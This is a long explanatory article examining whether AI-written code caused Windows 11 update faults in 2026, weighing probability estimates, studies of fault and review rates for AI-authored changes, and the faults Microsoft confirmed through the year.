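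In a hypothetical set of 1,000 changes, AI writes 300 and people write 700. If one in every hundred human changes causes a fault that gets past the tests, people cause seven faults. If AI is just as reliable, it causes three of the ten faults, or 30 percent. If its changes fail twice as often, it causes six of 13, or 46 percent. In general, AI's share of the faults is *sr* / (*sr* + 1 − *s*), where *s* is its share of the changes and *r* is its fault rate divided by the human rate.

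| AI's share of changes (*s*) | How often they fail, relative to others (*r*) | Chance that a given fault came from AI | Total faults, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 30% | The same |
| 0.3 | 2 | 46% | 30% more |
| 0.05 | 2 | About 10% | 5% more |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 18% | 15% fewer |

All these values are made up. Nadella's 20 to 30 percent cannot be used as *s*, because it was a share of code across the company, not of changes to Windows. The number of lines in a change also doesn't determine how much harm it does, since one wrong line can stop a PC from shutting down.

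Even so, the formula shows how much more often AI-written changes would have to fail for AI to be the more likely source of the shutdown fault. They would have to fail more than 2.3 times as often as changes written by people if AI wrote 30 percent of all changes, and more than 19 times as often if it wrote 5 percent.

A weaker version of the accusation is easier to defend. Neowin's writer found it hard to believe that none of the AI-written code had ended up in the January updates. Microsoft confirmed four faults that month, including the shutdown fault. If the faults were independent, and AI wrote 30 percent of the changes and was as reliable as human programmers, the chance that it wrote at least one of the four faulty changes is 76 percent. If AI wrote 5 percent of the changes, the chance falls to about 19 percent. Someone who thinks AI was widely used in Windows can therefore reasonably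 suspect that it caused at least one of the January faults, but can't say which.

One bad month isn't enough to work out *s*, the share of changes written by AI, or *r*, how many times as often those changes fail as people's do. If Windows normally has three confirmed faults a month and then has six, AI could have doubled the number by writing 30 percent of the changes if they failed 4.3 times as often as people's, or 5 percent if they failed 21 times as often. The total could also double without any contribution from AI if Microsoft made twice as many changes or its tests caught fewer mistakes. The increase could even be chance, because if faults occur independently at an average of three a month, about one month in 12 will have six or more.

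The number of faults is hard to establish. Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 update KB5074109 has been a disaster* (2026) reported an unusually high number of complaints about the January update, but could not tell whether they came from a small percentage of PCs or pointed to a wider failure. In April 2026, several headlines said that month's update was causing crashes and endless restarts. Windows Latest's *Windows update issues* (2026) traced these headlines to fewer than five forum complaints, which an "AI-slop report" had inflated. Once people expect Windows updates to be bad, they report more faults and journalists cover more of them, so the number of faults in the news will rise even if the software stays the same.

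Estimating *r* would require records of thousands of changes over many months, showing which ones AI drafted and which later caused faults. Only Microsoft could have such records for Windows.

### Whether people would have avoided the faults

A fault caused by AI-written code might have occurred even if a person had written the code. In the example where AI's changes fail twice as often, they cause six of the 13 faults, but people writing the same 300 changes would have caused three. The use of AI therefore accounts for only the other three, or 23 percent of the total. If AI is as reliable as people, its changes cause 30 percent of the faults, but using it makes Windows no worse. This assumes that the number of changes stays the same. If AI lets programmers make many more changes, the faults will increase even when each change is as safe as before.

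Earlier failures, such as the 2018 update that deleted users' files, show that Microsoft's programmers could release serious faults without AI, but not that people wrote the code that failed this time.

Silver told Warren that engineers review what the AI produces. If they did so in January, at least one engineer approved any faulty AI-written change and is partly responsible for the mistake. Some employees told Warren that developers were left to correct the agents' mistakes, which is tiring work and easy to do badly.

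However, careful code review may not have caught the shutdown fault, because it depended on the hardware and the version of Windows. A reviewer without an affected machine can approve a change that looks correct and works everywhere else. Testing on the affected hardware would have been the better safeguard, whether a person or an AI had written the change.

### Other explanations

The most popular rival explanation is that Microsoft has had too few testers since it reorganised its testing in 2014. This fits the shutdown fault well, because the fault depended on hardware differences of the kind that former tester Jerry Berg thought the company no longer covered. Readers commenting on Maruccia's article made the same complaint, and one recalled that Microsoft used to test updates on more than 150 configurations. But nobody outside the company knows which machines it tested KB5073455 on. The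 reorganisation was also more than 11 years old by January 2026, so it cannot by itself explain why that month was worse than others.

The layoffs of 2025 are more recent, and Neowin put them at around 15,000 in the first part of the year. Software engineers made up over 40 percent of about 2,000 cuts in Washington State, where Microsoft has its headquarters, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Is Coding at Microsoft*. A team that loses the person who understands an old component will make more mistakes in it. Neowin took the layoffs as a sign of AI's role, saying that AI had replaced most of the people who left, but gave no source. The effect on quality would be the same if nobody had replaced them. How many of them worked on Windows or its startup code is unknown, as is AI's share of that code.

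Neowin's writer also considered technical debt, the buildup of shortcuts and compromises that makes a program hard to change safely. Several of Maruccia's readers thought this was the main problem, and it fits the fact that only older versions of Windows had the shutdown fault. But the old code was already there in December, when PCs still shut down, so a recent change must have triggered the fault, and the code's age is no guide to who made that change. The writer thought technical debt made using AI more alarming, because a chatbot was the last thing anyone should use to change fragile old code. That would be a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that Microsoft had used a chatbot on this code.

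HotHardware raised the question of AI, then offered a milder explanation: Windows runs on such a huge variety of hardware that some combinations will always go wrong. This fits the shutdown fault, which did not affect PCs with AMD or ARM64 processors. It is a poor explanation for the failed sign-ins to cloud PCs, which Microsoft did not link to any particular hardware.

Other critics pointed to the pace of development. Windows Central's *Windows president addresses current state of Windows 11 after AI backlash* says that new features once had a year or more of testing, but that Microsoft now sometimes releases them within weeks of the first preview. That may well be true of the newest versions, but the January package for 23H2 contained fixes rather than hurried new features. The pace of feature work is therefore unlikely to have caused the shutdown fault directly.

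Microsoft's focus on AI could also have harmed Windows even if AI wrote none of the code. *Windows 11 To Get a 2026 AI Tax Break* (Helm, 2026) describes an "AI tax", the burden that every Microsoft product group bears in promoting the company's AI strategy. Engineers who are adding Copilot buttons have less time to repair older features or test updates. This argument is close to Landymore's complaint, and it does not require guessing who wrote which code. Showing that the tax contributed to the January faults would still require figures on how many people Microsoft moved from maintenance to AI features, which the company has not published.

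These explanations are compatible with one another and with the use of AI. A programmer short of time could accept a poor AI suggestion for a fragile old component, and a reduced test team could then miss the resulting bug. The shutdown fault's dependence on hardware and on older versions of Windows is documented. The other explanations describe possible causes, without evidence that any of them produced the fault.

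### Microsoft's response

Microsoft does not seem to have said publicly whether AI-written code was involved in any of the January faults. Its closest statement came three weeks earlier, after the uproar over Galen Hunt's job advertisement. Frank X. Shaw, the company's head of communications, confirmed to Windows Latest that Microsoft had no plans to rewrite Windows 11 with AI (*Microsoft denies rewriting Windows 11 using AI*, 2025). Like Hunt's clarification, this left open whether Windows engineers used AI for smaller jobs.

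The lack of a statement is weak evidence either way. Microsoft seldom explains how a faulty change came about. If its AI had caused the fault, it would have had an obvious reason to keep quiet. If AI had played no part, a denial would have helped Microsoft in January, but people would then have asked the same question about every later fault.

To answer the accusation properly, Microsoft would have to find the faulty lines in its change history and say whether a person or an AI tool drafted them. This may not always be possible. An agent that submits a whole change leaves a record, but, as Warren pointed out, an engineer can also paste in code from an AI tool. The history may then show only the engineer's name.

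## What studies have found about faults in AI-written code

Only Microsoft could count how often AI-written changes to Windows fail, but researchers have made such counts for other software. One group used a software company's internal records, and others used GitHub, the website where many open-source projects keep their code and its history. Their results disagree, but they give a rough idea of how much AI and human programmers differ.

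### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months. The company measured output in pull requests, proposed changes that colleagues usually review before someone merges them into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the result using records of 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The study compared each developer's monthly output before and after the developer started using AI. It used colleagues whose AI use had not changed to estimate what would probably have happened anyway.

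The average active developer made 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company was labelling about 90 percent of changes as AI-authored. AI probably caused only part of the increase. The researchers' main estimate is that it raised a developer's output by about half.

Changes that undo earlier ones, called "reverts", made up a slightly smaller share of all changes at the end than at the start.

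Even if the reversal rate stays the same, a company that merges more changes will have more faults to deal with. For example, a company that later reverses 2 percent of its changes would have 20 reversals if it merged 1,000 changes a month, and 40 if it merged 2,000.

The increase per developer was smaller than that. The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, reversals per developer had risen by a factor of 1.4 and all changes per developer by a factor of 1.8. But the company also had more developers by then, and its total number of changes had roughly tripled. If the share of reversals fell by less than a third, as "slightly" implies, the company as a whole had more than twice as many reversals as before.

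Counting reversals also misses many faults. Programmers often correct a mistake with a further change, especially if newer code already depends on the faulty code. Some companies can switch the faulty change off, as Microsoft does with Known Issue Rollback. Neither repair counts as a reversal, and faults that nobody has noticed aren't counted either.

Bug fixes per developer rose about 2.6 times, faster than changes in general. AI may have caused more bugs, or it may have given developers time to repair old ones. He and colleagues could not tell which, because they lacked the company's records of reported faults. They did check what developers worked on in the week after merging a change. After AI-authored changes, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature.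 Developers who used AI seem to have been busier with everything. The check is crude, since a later fix may be unrelated to the earlier change.

### More changes in each release

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been about as active in the same week a year earlier, when the tools were less common. Their basic measure was the commit, a set of edits that a developer saves to the project's history.

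Autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40 percent. The increase reached 140 percent when developers also used agents that worked alongside them, and 180 percent with agents that worked on their own. But developers worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases. The researchers think these increases were smaller because people still had to do the later work, such as reviewing the code and preparing it for release.

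The study could measure quality only indirectly, by how much people used new apps. Its numbers still suggest how releases could become less reliable even if AI writes code as well as people do. If commits rise to 2.8 times their old number and releases to 1.3 times, the average release contains about 2.2 times as many commits. If each commit is as likely as before to contain a fault, the average release also has about 2.2 times as many faults. That estimate is probably too high, because many commits go into projects that never reach a release.

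The same reasoning applies to Windows. Microsoft releases its regular security updates once a month however much code its engineers write, so any extra changes go into the same number of packages. It is not publicly known whether Windows engineers made more changes in 2025. Heilman and others studied 16,223 Microsoft engineers and found that they submitted about 40 percent more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most, according to He and colleagues. Some of the increase may be because people use AI more when they have more to do.

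### Repairs in the weeks after a change

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) counted repairs that a count of reversals would miss. They compared 2,012 merged changes by coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot, with 4,063 by people. All the changes came from popular open-source projects, and nearly all were from the first half of 2025.

For each change, the researchers searched for a bug fix merged within the next 30 days that edited at least one of the same files. Two changes can touch the same file for unrelated reasons, so the researchers had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, decide whether the fix repaired the earlier change. They checked 60 of the pairs it accepted and agreed with 54.

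By this count, 3.68 percent of the agents' changes needed a repair, compared with 2.34 percent of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for an agent's change as for a person's. Half of the repairs came in the first week.

If AI wrote 30 percent of the changes to Windows, the ratio would have to be above 2.3 for AI to be the more likely source of a given fault. The study found a ratio of 1.6, but from only 74 repaired changes by agents and 95 by people, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.4.

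Agents and people may also have worked on different tasks. About 70 percent of the repairs were written by the same agent that made the original change. Someone who works with an agent all day may return to the code and fix small faults that a volunteer would leave for months. Those extra repairs would make the agent's changes look worse than they were.

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, found no such disadvantage, although they started from the same public collection of agents' changes. They compared 2,275 merged changes by agents with 2,275 by people, all in Python projects. They found later bug fixes by searching descriptions for words such as "fix", "crash" and "broken", and traced each bug back to the change that introduced it. They split each project's time using agents into four equal periods. In every period,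 a smaller share of agents' changes than of people's introduced a bug, but the difference was always tiny and statistically significant only in the last period.

The methods differ enough to explain some of the disagreement. A word search also finds "fixes" to spelling or formatting, and a 30-day limit misses bugs that take longer to find. The Python study also ran until November 2025, so it included newer agents. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' result is somewhat more convincing, because they checked that each repair belonged to the change being studied and compared agents with people working on the same projects. The two studies suggest that agents' changes in 2025 failed about as often as people's, or perhaps up to twice as often, which does not support the idea that AI-written code is many times worse.

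*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous and Chowdhury, 2026) examined breaking changes, which alter something that other programs rely on. An automatic check found them in 3.45 percent of 7,191 changes that AI agents made to Python projects, a lower overall rate than in 1,402 changes by people. But the title also calls agents "risky maintainers", which matters for an old release such as Windows 11 version 23H2 because it gets little except maintenance.

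### Complexity and review

AI can also make code harder to maintain without breaking it immediately. For *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026), researchers ran SonarQube, a program that searches code for suspicious patterns, on bug fixes that AI agents had written and projects had accepted. The agents had often repeated the same text in several places or written functions that were hard to follow. Outright bugs were less common, but SonarQube often gave them its highest severity rating. Agents that contributed more left more problems, mainly because they had changed more code. The results don't show whether people's fixes would have been cleaner.

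Problems of this kind can last. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research by Liu and others in which 22.7 percent of the issues that such programs found in agents' code were still in the latest version of the project. A study of open-source projects by Hao He and others found that adopting the AI code editor Cursor increased speed in the short term and complexity in the long term. In a controlled experiment by Borg and others, however, developers who took over code that colleagues had written with AI had no more trouble changing it than those who took over code written without AI.

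Complexity could become a serious problem for Windows over several years, but it is a poor explanation for the faults in version 23H2. Microsoft released that version in 2023, so most of its code is older than AI coding agents.

Code review has changed faster. At the company that doubled its output, the number of changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. He and colleagues found that people reviewed 89 percent of changes before the rise and 68 percent at the end. The share that AI reviewed automatically rose from about 19 percent to 84 percent, while the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39 percent to 21 percent. In many of the remaining reviews, a colleague only clicked to approve.

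*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives figures for 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of code changes that showed no trace of AI. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did. By June 2026, reviewers were leaving only 36 percent as many comments per thousand lines on AI changes as in early 2024. The rate for other changes had fallen almost as far, to 46 percent, so AI may also weaken the review of code that people write themselves, perhaps because reviewers have much more to read.

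The link between lighter review and more faults is less clear. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data as a whole, the agents' changes that later needed repair had received slightly less review. But among changes of similar size in the same project, those with more review activity were more likely to need repair. Presumably, difficult code both draws more comments from reviewers and fails more often. The amount of review is therefore a poor sign of whether a change is safe.

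Microsoft's Amanda Silver said the company's engineers review what AI produces. These studies are a reason to ask what that review involves, since a careful reading and a quick approval look much the same in a company's statistics.

### Can AI write low-level code?

In a January 2026 article, Neowin assumed that AI had not written Windows kernel code, partly because AI was worse at C and C++ than at other languages. By mid-2026, that was no longer a good reason to think AI couldn't do such work.

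The best-known example is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, as in C, and this had led to a steady stream of crashes and memory leaks. In May 2026 he had Anthropic's Claude translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory mistakes. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, says that this took 11 days and that a small team would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an early version of its Claude Fable 5 model.

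Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude deciding how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the decisions down as a guide. He tried the translation on three files before starting on all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file, two others looked for errors with instructions to assume that the code was wrong, and a fourth made the corrections. At the peak, Claude was writing about 1,300 lines a minute, none of which worked yet. It then fixed the errors the compiler reported and worked through Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks, until they passed.

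The reviewing copies caught some subtle faults. In one case, the new code sent another component a request to close a connection, then immediately released memory that the component was still using and would later have released again. The code looked reasonable, and the Rust compiler had accepted it. Such mistakes in an operating system can cause crashes or security holes.

In July Willison (2026) searched the copy of Claude Code on his Mac and found the names of 563 Rust files from Bun, although Bun's developers had not yet published a regular release of the Rust version. He concluded that the Rust version was already running on millions of devices.

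The translation of Bun leaves little doubt that AI could write large amounts of working low-level code by mid-2026. It is weaker evidence about regressions. Bun's tests show that the new program behaves like the old one in the situations they cover, but a fault elsewhere would go unnoticed until a user ran into it. A translation is also unusually easy to test, because the old program already gives the right answers. An engineer who closes a security hole has to change how the program behaves, and no earlier version shows exactly how the new one should work. Rust's compiler also provided protection that an engineer repairing old C code would not have.

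Sumner used a model that did not exist when Microsoft's engineers were preparing the January updates, so his success doesn't show how well the tools of late 2025 would have handled Windows code.

After GitHub released its Copilot coding agent in May 2025, however, Microsoft began testing it on the .NET runtime, the software that runs programs written for .NET. The runtime has millions of lines of C#, C++ and assembly, the language closest to the processor's own instructions. Though it isn't the Windows kernel, it is old, complicated and critical to many other programs. The testing seems to weaken Neowin's argument that Microsoft would keep AI away from such code.

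### Fixes for older versions

Backporting fixes from newer versions is the task most like Microsoft's work on version 23H2. *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well software can do this. The main test used 634 security fixes from C and C++ projects, all from 2024 or later. The tools had to adapt some fixes to an older version, and others to another branch of the same project or to a related project. An automatic fix counted as successful if it matched the developers' own or if reviewers judged the differences harmless. The best tool was PortGPT, an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4o model.

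| What had to change in the fix | Cases | PortGPT's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 162 | 85.2% |
| Only its position in the code | 297 | 74.4% |
| Names or other details of syntax | 79 | 49.4% |
| Its logic or structure | 96 | 24.0% |

One of the hardest cases was a Linux kernel fix that developers had to adapt for GrapheneOS, a phone operating system based on Android. The original fix stored a new setting in a data structure that the GrapheneOS code did not have. The developers had to pass the setting through a chain of four functions instead, and none of the tools managed this.

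These success rates are out of date, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the models available in late 2025 were much better. The pattern probably still holds, since a fix is harder for both people and AI to adapt when the surrounding code has a different structure. The study can't show whether people or AI adapt fixes better, because it used the developers' own fixes as the correct answers, so the developers could not be marked wrong.

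A badly adapted fix may have caused the shutdown fault, which occurred only in older versions of Windows. Even an AI tool from 2024 would probably have applied the fix correctly if the older versions needed no changes to it, but would probably have failed if their code had a different structure. An engineer could easily have made a mistake in the second case too. Microsoft has not published enough about its code to show which case applies.

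For 45 of their cases, Yang and colleagues ran the repaired programs to check whether an attack still succeeded and whether the programs otherwise worked normally. This exposed some failures that comparing the code had missed. But even this kind of test would have missed the shutdown fault unless someone had tried to shut down one of the affected Intel PCs.

Studies that count repairs in open-source projects could also miss a fault like this one, because many of those projects are web tools and Python packages, which behave much the same on any processor. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also stopped looking for repairs 30 days after each change joined the shared code. Microsoft's engineers must have finished the faulty January change some time before its release on 13 January, and the full repair came 28 days after that release, on 10 February. The same method could therefore have recorded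 that change as one that never needed a repair.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers who adopted AI made about 44 percent more changes in repositories created since 2022 but only about 12 percent more in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. If Microsoft's experience was similar, AI added few extra changes to an old release like 23H2. The argument that more changes bring more faults would then apply better to the newest versions of Windows, which did not have the shutdown fault.

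Nobody seems to have published a study in which engineers and AI tools adapt the same security fixes to an old operating system and the results are tested on many kinds of hardware. Such a study would be closer to the circumstances of the Windows 11 fault.

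## Microsoft's quality promises and the updates of February to December 2026

The months after January 2026 offer some evidence of how Windows fared, which studies of open-source software cannot show. Microsoft promised to make Windows more reliable. It also began using AI to find security flaws much faster than before, so each monthly update contained many more fixes.

### What Microsoft promised

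Pavan Davuluri took charge of Windows in September 2025 and first mentioned a push for quality in January 2026, according to a timeline from the podcast network TWiT (2026). The show notes for *Windows Weekly 969* also list a plan to address Windows 11's quality problems during the year. In February Nadella announced leadership changes, including a new executive role for quality.

Davuluri set out the details on 20 March in *Our commitment to Windows quality* (Microsoft, 2026), a letter to Windows Insiders. He promised fewer crashes, better drivers (the programs that let Windows control hardware), one restart a month for updates, and fewer Copilot buttons. He also promised "broader testing across real-world hardware" before new features reached Insiders.

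The shutdown fault affected only certain Intel PCs, so testing on more hardware would address a weakness. But Davuluri promised this testing for new features being sent to Insiders, who do not receive the coming month's security fixes. If a security fix caused the fault, the new testing might not have caught it.

The letter gave no target for crashes or faulty updates, so nobody can check whether Microsoft has met those promises. *Trust But Verify*, a column on the news site Thurrott, called the letter "a curious combination of specific and vague".

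Nadella made his remark about fans on the earnings call for Microsoft's fiscal third quarter, which ran from January to March 2026. ITPro's *We are focused on fundamentals, prioritizing quality, and serving our core users* reported that he told analysts the company was doing "the foundational work required to win back fans" of Windows, Xbox, Bing and Edge. He mentioned a simpler Windows Update and better performance on PCs with little memory. ITPro also cited a Windows Central report about an internal project, "Windows K2", to improve performance and reliability.

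### What users could check

Microsoft had made some of the promised changes by 1 May, according to its *Windows quality update* (2026). It had removed the "Ask Copilot" button from Snipping Tool and Photos, and was moving Insiders to two main channels, Experimental and Beta. It was also ending the gradual rollout of new features in the Beta channel, so everyone who installed a build would get the same features.

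The changes to updating took longer to reach ordinary users. Insiders in the Experimental channel could try installing Windows, .NET and driver updates with a single monthly restart. Their power menu also kept the plain "Shut down" and "Restart" options when an update was waiting. These changes gave people more control over when to install updates but did not make the updates safer.

In May Microsoft also started a Driver Quality Initiative, aimed at the hardware makers and other companies that write most drivers. On 31 July, in Microsoft's *Windows quality* (2026), Davuluri reported better connections to docking stations and fewer failures to find printers, but gave no figures. Many of the year's improvements had reached only Insiders by then, and he expected a wider release to begin in the autumn.

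In its post of 9 July, Microsoft announced the use of AI to choose regression tests, which seems to be the only new method it has announced for testing security fixes. The post also mentioned the Security Update Validation Program, a group of outside testers, but Microsoft had described a similar group in 2018.

### How AI enlarged the updates

The same post explained why users would see more security fixes in each update. Microsoft had built a system called MDASH, which uses several AI models to search for flaws across the Windows code. One part scans important programs, and models from different families then debate whether each suspected flaw exists. A second part tries to prove that the remaining flaws are real. Only the most certain findings go to engineers, who would otherwise spend much of their time on false alarms.

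People outside Microsoft also use AI to find flaws. Benoît Sevens used Anthropic's Claude to find an Outlook flaw, fixed in November, that attackers were already exploiting, according to *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row* (Greig, 2026).

Krebs on Security (2026) reported that Microsoft fixed at least 570 flaws in July, a record at the time. The number covers Windows and Microsoft's other software but excludes flaws in Chromium, the open-source code behind Microsoft's Edge browser. Brian Krebs, who runs the site, explained the exclusion in the comments after a reader gave a total of 622. Other publications sometimes include Chromium flaws.

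Microsoft patched at least 974 flaws in September, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Plugs Nearly 1,000 Security Holes* (2026). The total included flaws in products other than Windows. The headline of Tom's Guide's *Microsoft just patched over 1,000 flaws in Windows* overstated the number, though the article itself said "nearly 1,000". Microsoft first patched more than 1,000 flaws on a single Patch Tuesday in October.

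KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) has the most consistent count of flaws. It counts every flaw in Microsoft's own products in the month Microsoft first published it, and leaves out flaws in Chromium and other companies' code. Its monthly totals are higher than the Patch Tuesday totals because Microsoft also publishes some flaws on other days.

| Month | Reported for Patch Tuesday 2026 | Whole month, 2026 | Whole month, 2025 |
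|---|---|---|---|
| June | 208 | 220 | 72 |
| July | At least 570 | 662 | 137 |
| August | More than 420 | 457 | 116 |
| September | At least 974 | 998 | 94 |
| October | 1,413 | 1,475 | 180 |
| November | 1,093 | 1,115 | 71 |

KBY Technologies counted 5,552 flaws from January to November 2026, 4.7 times as many as in the same months of 2025. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) gave a total of more than 5,100.

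Counts for a single day can differ too. *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws* (Muncaster, 2026) gave a higher figure for November than the other reports, perhaps because it included other companies' code. Even that figure was below October's 1,413, so November wasn't a record.

Of the 1,094 flaws that Microsoft formally listed in November, 726 were in Windows and 174 in Office, according to *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday* (Otto, 2026). About a third of the flaws were outside Windows, so fixing them could not have broken Windows directly.

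### Why more fixes could mean more faults

Any change to Windows has some chance of breaking something, so more security fixes can bring more regressions, just as more AI-written changes can. If people wrote all the fixes and one in 500 caused a fault that got past the tests, a month with 75 fixes would have a 14 percent chance of at least one such fault. A month with 726 fixes would have a 77 percent chance, even if the engineers were just as careful.

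The failure rate is made up, and the number of flaws can differ from the number of code changes, because one change can close several flaws and a flaw in several versions of Windows may need a separate fix for each. Fixes to the same component can also interfere with one another. Nobody seems to have measured whether Windows updates with more fixes have more faults, so the link is an inference. Krebs on Security made the same inference in July, writing that the chances of stability problems "probably increase quite a bit" with so many patches.

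Each fix could also get less testing, because Microsoft still has about a month between regular updates, however many fixes it has to test. Its customers have the same problem, and experts told Krebs on Security that many organisations were already struggling to test and install so many fixes. Microsoft's use of AI to choose tests may make up for some of this.

The growth is also in security fixes, which generally have no rollback switch. A company that removes a faulty update now loses hundreds of protections. Delaying an update is also risky, because a patch can help attackers target PCs that do not have it yet. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative wrote on his blog, as Otto reported, that AI was better at working out a flaw from its patch than at finding and exploiting flaws in closed-source software.

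So AI could make Windows updates less reliable without writing any of their code. That would not explain the January faults, because the large increase in flaws came only in July. KBY Technologies counted 124 flaws in January 2026, fewer than the 165 in January 2025.

The number of faults Microsoft has confirmed does not closely follow the number of fixes either. Microsoft confirmed four faults in January. The August update for versions 24H2 and 25H2 was part of a much larger release, but its support page lists only one fault. These lists are incomplete and the faults differ in seriousness, so this is only weak evidence against the inference.

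### Faults from spring to early autumn

The first setback came about two weeks after Davuluri's letter, when Microsoft paused a preview update because of installation errors, according to an ITPro headline. This was embarrassing, though previews are partly meant to catch such faults early. In May, the regular update failed to install on some PCs with too little free space on the EFI partition, the small part of the disk that holds the startup files. Microsoft has since listed that fault as resolved.

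Another fault, like the shutdown fault, involved the hypervisor. After the KB5089573 package, some PCs crashed while restarting or while running virtual machines or games. Microsoft fixed this in June, according to its *June 9, 2026—KB5094126 (OS Builds 26200.8655 and 26100.8655)* (2026), but did not say what was wrong with the code.

The June update caused a harmless fault in the Recycle Bin. When users permanently deleted a file, the confirmation message showed an internal name such as "$Rxxxxx" instead of the file's own name. The file still had its proper name in the Recycle Bin and kept it if restored. A more troublesome fault stopped some other companies' programs, including dental software and the reference manager Zotero, from opening Word, Excel and other Office programs.

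Some users also lost custom folder icons and names in June, but Microsoft had intended that change. To close a security hole, Windows began treating the desktop.ini files that store these settings more cautiously if they came from downloads or other computers.

The BitLocker reports are less certain. BitLocker encrypts a PC's disk and can demand a long recovery key if it detects an unexpected change at startup. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft's June update fixed 208 security flaws*, said the update had locked people out of business PCs this way, and also reported freezes and OneDrive failures. Windows Latest (2026) also saw reports of the BitLocker prompts but noted that Microsoft had not acknowledged them. Microsoft's page for the June update doesn't list the prompts, so the update may not have caused them.

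In July Microsoft released an out-of-band update four days after Patch Tuesday. A later support page lists the update but doesn't make its purpose clear. Microsoft may have released it because some Dell PCs were restarting in a loop after the July updates. A reader of Krebs on Security mentioned a Microsoft advisory about that problem.

The best-documented fault of the summer followed the 11 August update, KB5121003. Games such as ARC Raiders and THE FINALS froze or closed, and some PCs restarted without warning. Notebookcheck reported the crashes while Microsoft's release notes still listed no known issues. Microsoft added the fault to those notes on 20 August and later linked the crashes to a driver called inpoutx64.

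This driver gives ordinary programs direct access to hardware. According to Harper (2026), in *Microsoft Admits Latest Windows 11 Update May Break Your Games*, it was designed for old equipment such as parallel ports but is now used mainly by programs that monitor hardware or control RGB lighting. A player might therefore have installed it with a keyboard or a set of case lights without knowing.

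TechSpot's *Microsoft confirms latest Windows 11 update is crashing games and rebooting PCs* (2026) reported that one user had an AI model analyse the memory record of a crash. The analysis suggested that the driver had always contained a mistake in how it closed a handle, a reference that a program uses to reach something in Windows, and that Windows had allowed the mistake until the update made its checks stricter. This would explain why an old driver suddenly failed, but Microsoft has not confirmed it. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 August Update gaming issues* (2026) found it unclear what Microsoft had changed.

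On 27 August Microsoft (2026) announced that Windows would block the driver, which would let the games start normally. Home PCs received the block automatically, while companies that managed their own PCs had to apply it themselves. People whose lighting software needed the driver presumably lost some of its functions.

Teams and the new version of Outlook also stopped opening on some PCs with Arm processors. A user who reported this in August had also seen it after the June update, and had fixed it then by removing that update. Microsoft acknowledged the fault on 3 September, according to its *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026). The next day it acknowledged another fault, which made some PCs lose their desktop background.

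The large September update brought further complaints about AMD graphics, sound and backups. Tom's Guide reported on 15 September that the update had introduced several bugs, and suggested that some readers wait before installing it. As with the Nvidia reports in January, the symptoms alone don't show whether Windows or the graphics driver was at fault.

### The disc-burning driver

The most serious fault of late 2026 also involved an old driver. Windows 11 updates released since October, including that month's KB5124010, could stop a PC from starting. The PC might freeze at the Windows logo, restart repeatedly, or open the Automatic Repair screen.

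The driver, PxHlpa64.sys, came from Sonic Solutions and helped programs write CDs and DVDs. Old software from Adobe, Roxio, Corel and Sonic installed it, according to *Windows 11 lockouts being caused by legacy optical disc driver, says Microsoft* (Tyson, 2026). A PC that had run such a program years ago could still have the driver, even if it no longer had a disc drive.

According to GeekRadar's *The old DVD-burning driver that can stop Windows 11 from starting* (2026), the clash affects four releases of Windows 11, but only on PCs that have driver version 3.1.16 or earlier and virtualization-based security turned on. Versions 3.1.17 and later work normally. The shutdown fault also involved virtualization-based security, but this doesn't show that the two faults had the same cause.

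Microsoft had confirmed the clash by 3 December, about seven weeks after October's Patch Tuesday. Until it releases a repair, users whose PCs won't start have to open the Command Prompt in the Windows Recovery Environment and rename a file. The next regular update was due on 8 December.

| Update | Fault | Acknowledged by Microsoft | Repair | Cause Microsoft gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Wrong file name when deleting from the Recycle Bin | 18 June | 23 June | None |
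| 9 June | Some programs could not open Office | 16 June | 14 July | None |
| 9 June | BitLocker recovery prompts | Not listed | Unclear | None |
| 11 August | Game crashes and restarts | 20 August | 27 August | Conflict with the inpoutx64 driver |
| October onwards | PCs that would not start | By 3 December | Not yet released on 3 December | Conflict with an old disc-burning driver |

In both driver conflicts, the other company's code had worked with Windows before Microsoft's update, so users experienced a regression. Microsoft could still reasonably blame the driver if the driver had relied on something that was never safe. The two cases also show how hard the promised hardware testing is, because even a laboratory that owns every current laptop might not have a DVD program from many years ago installed on any of them. Neither explanation shows whether a person or an AI wrote the change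 in Windows.

### Was 2026 worse than earlier years?

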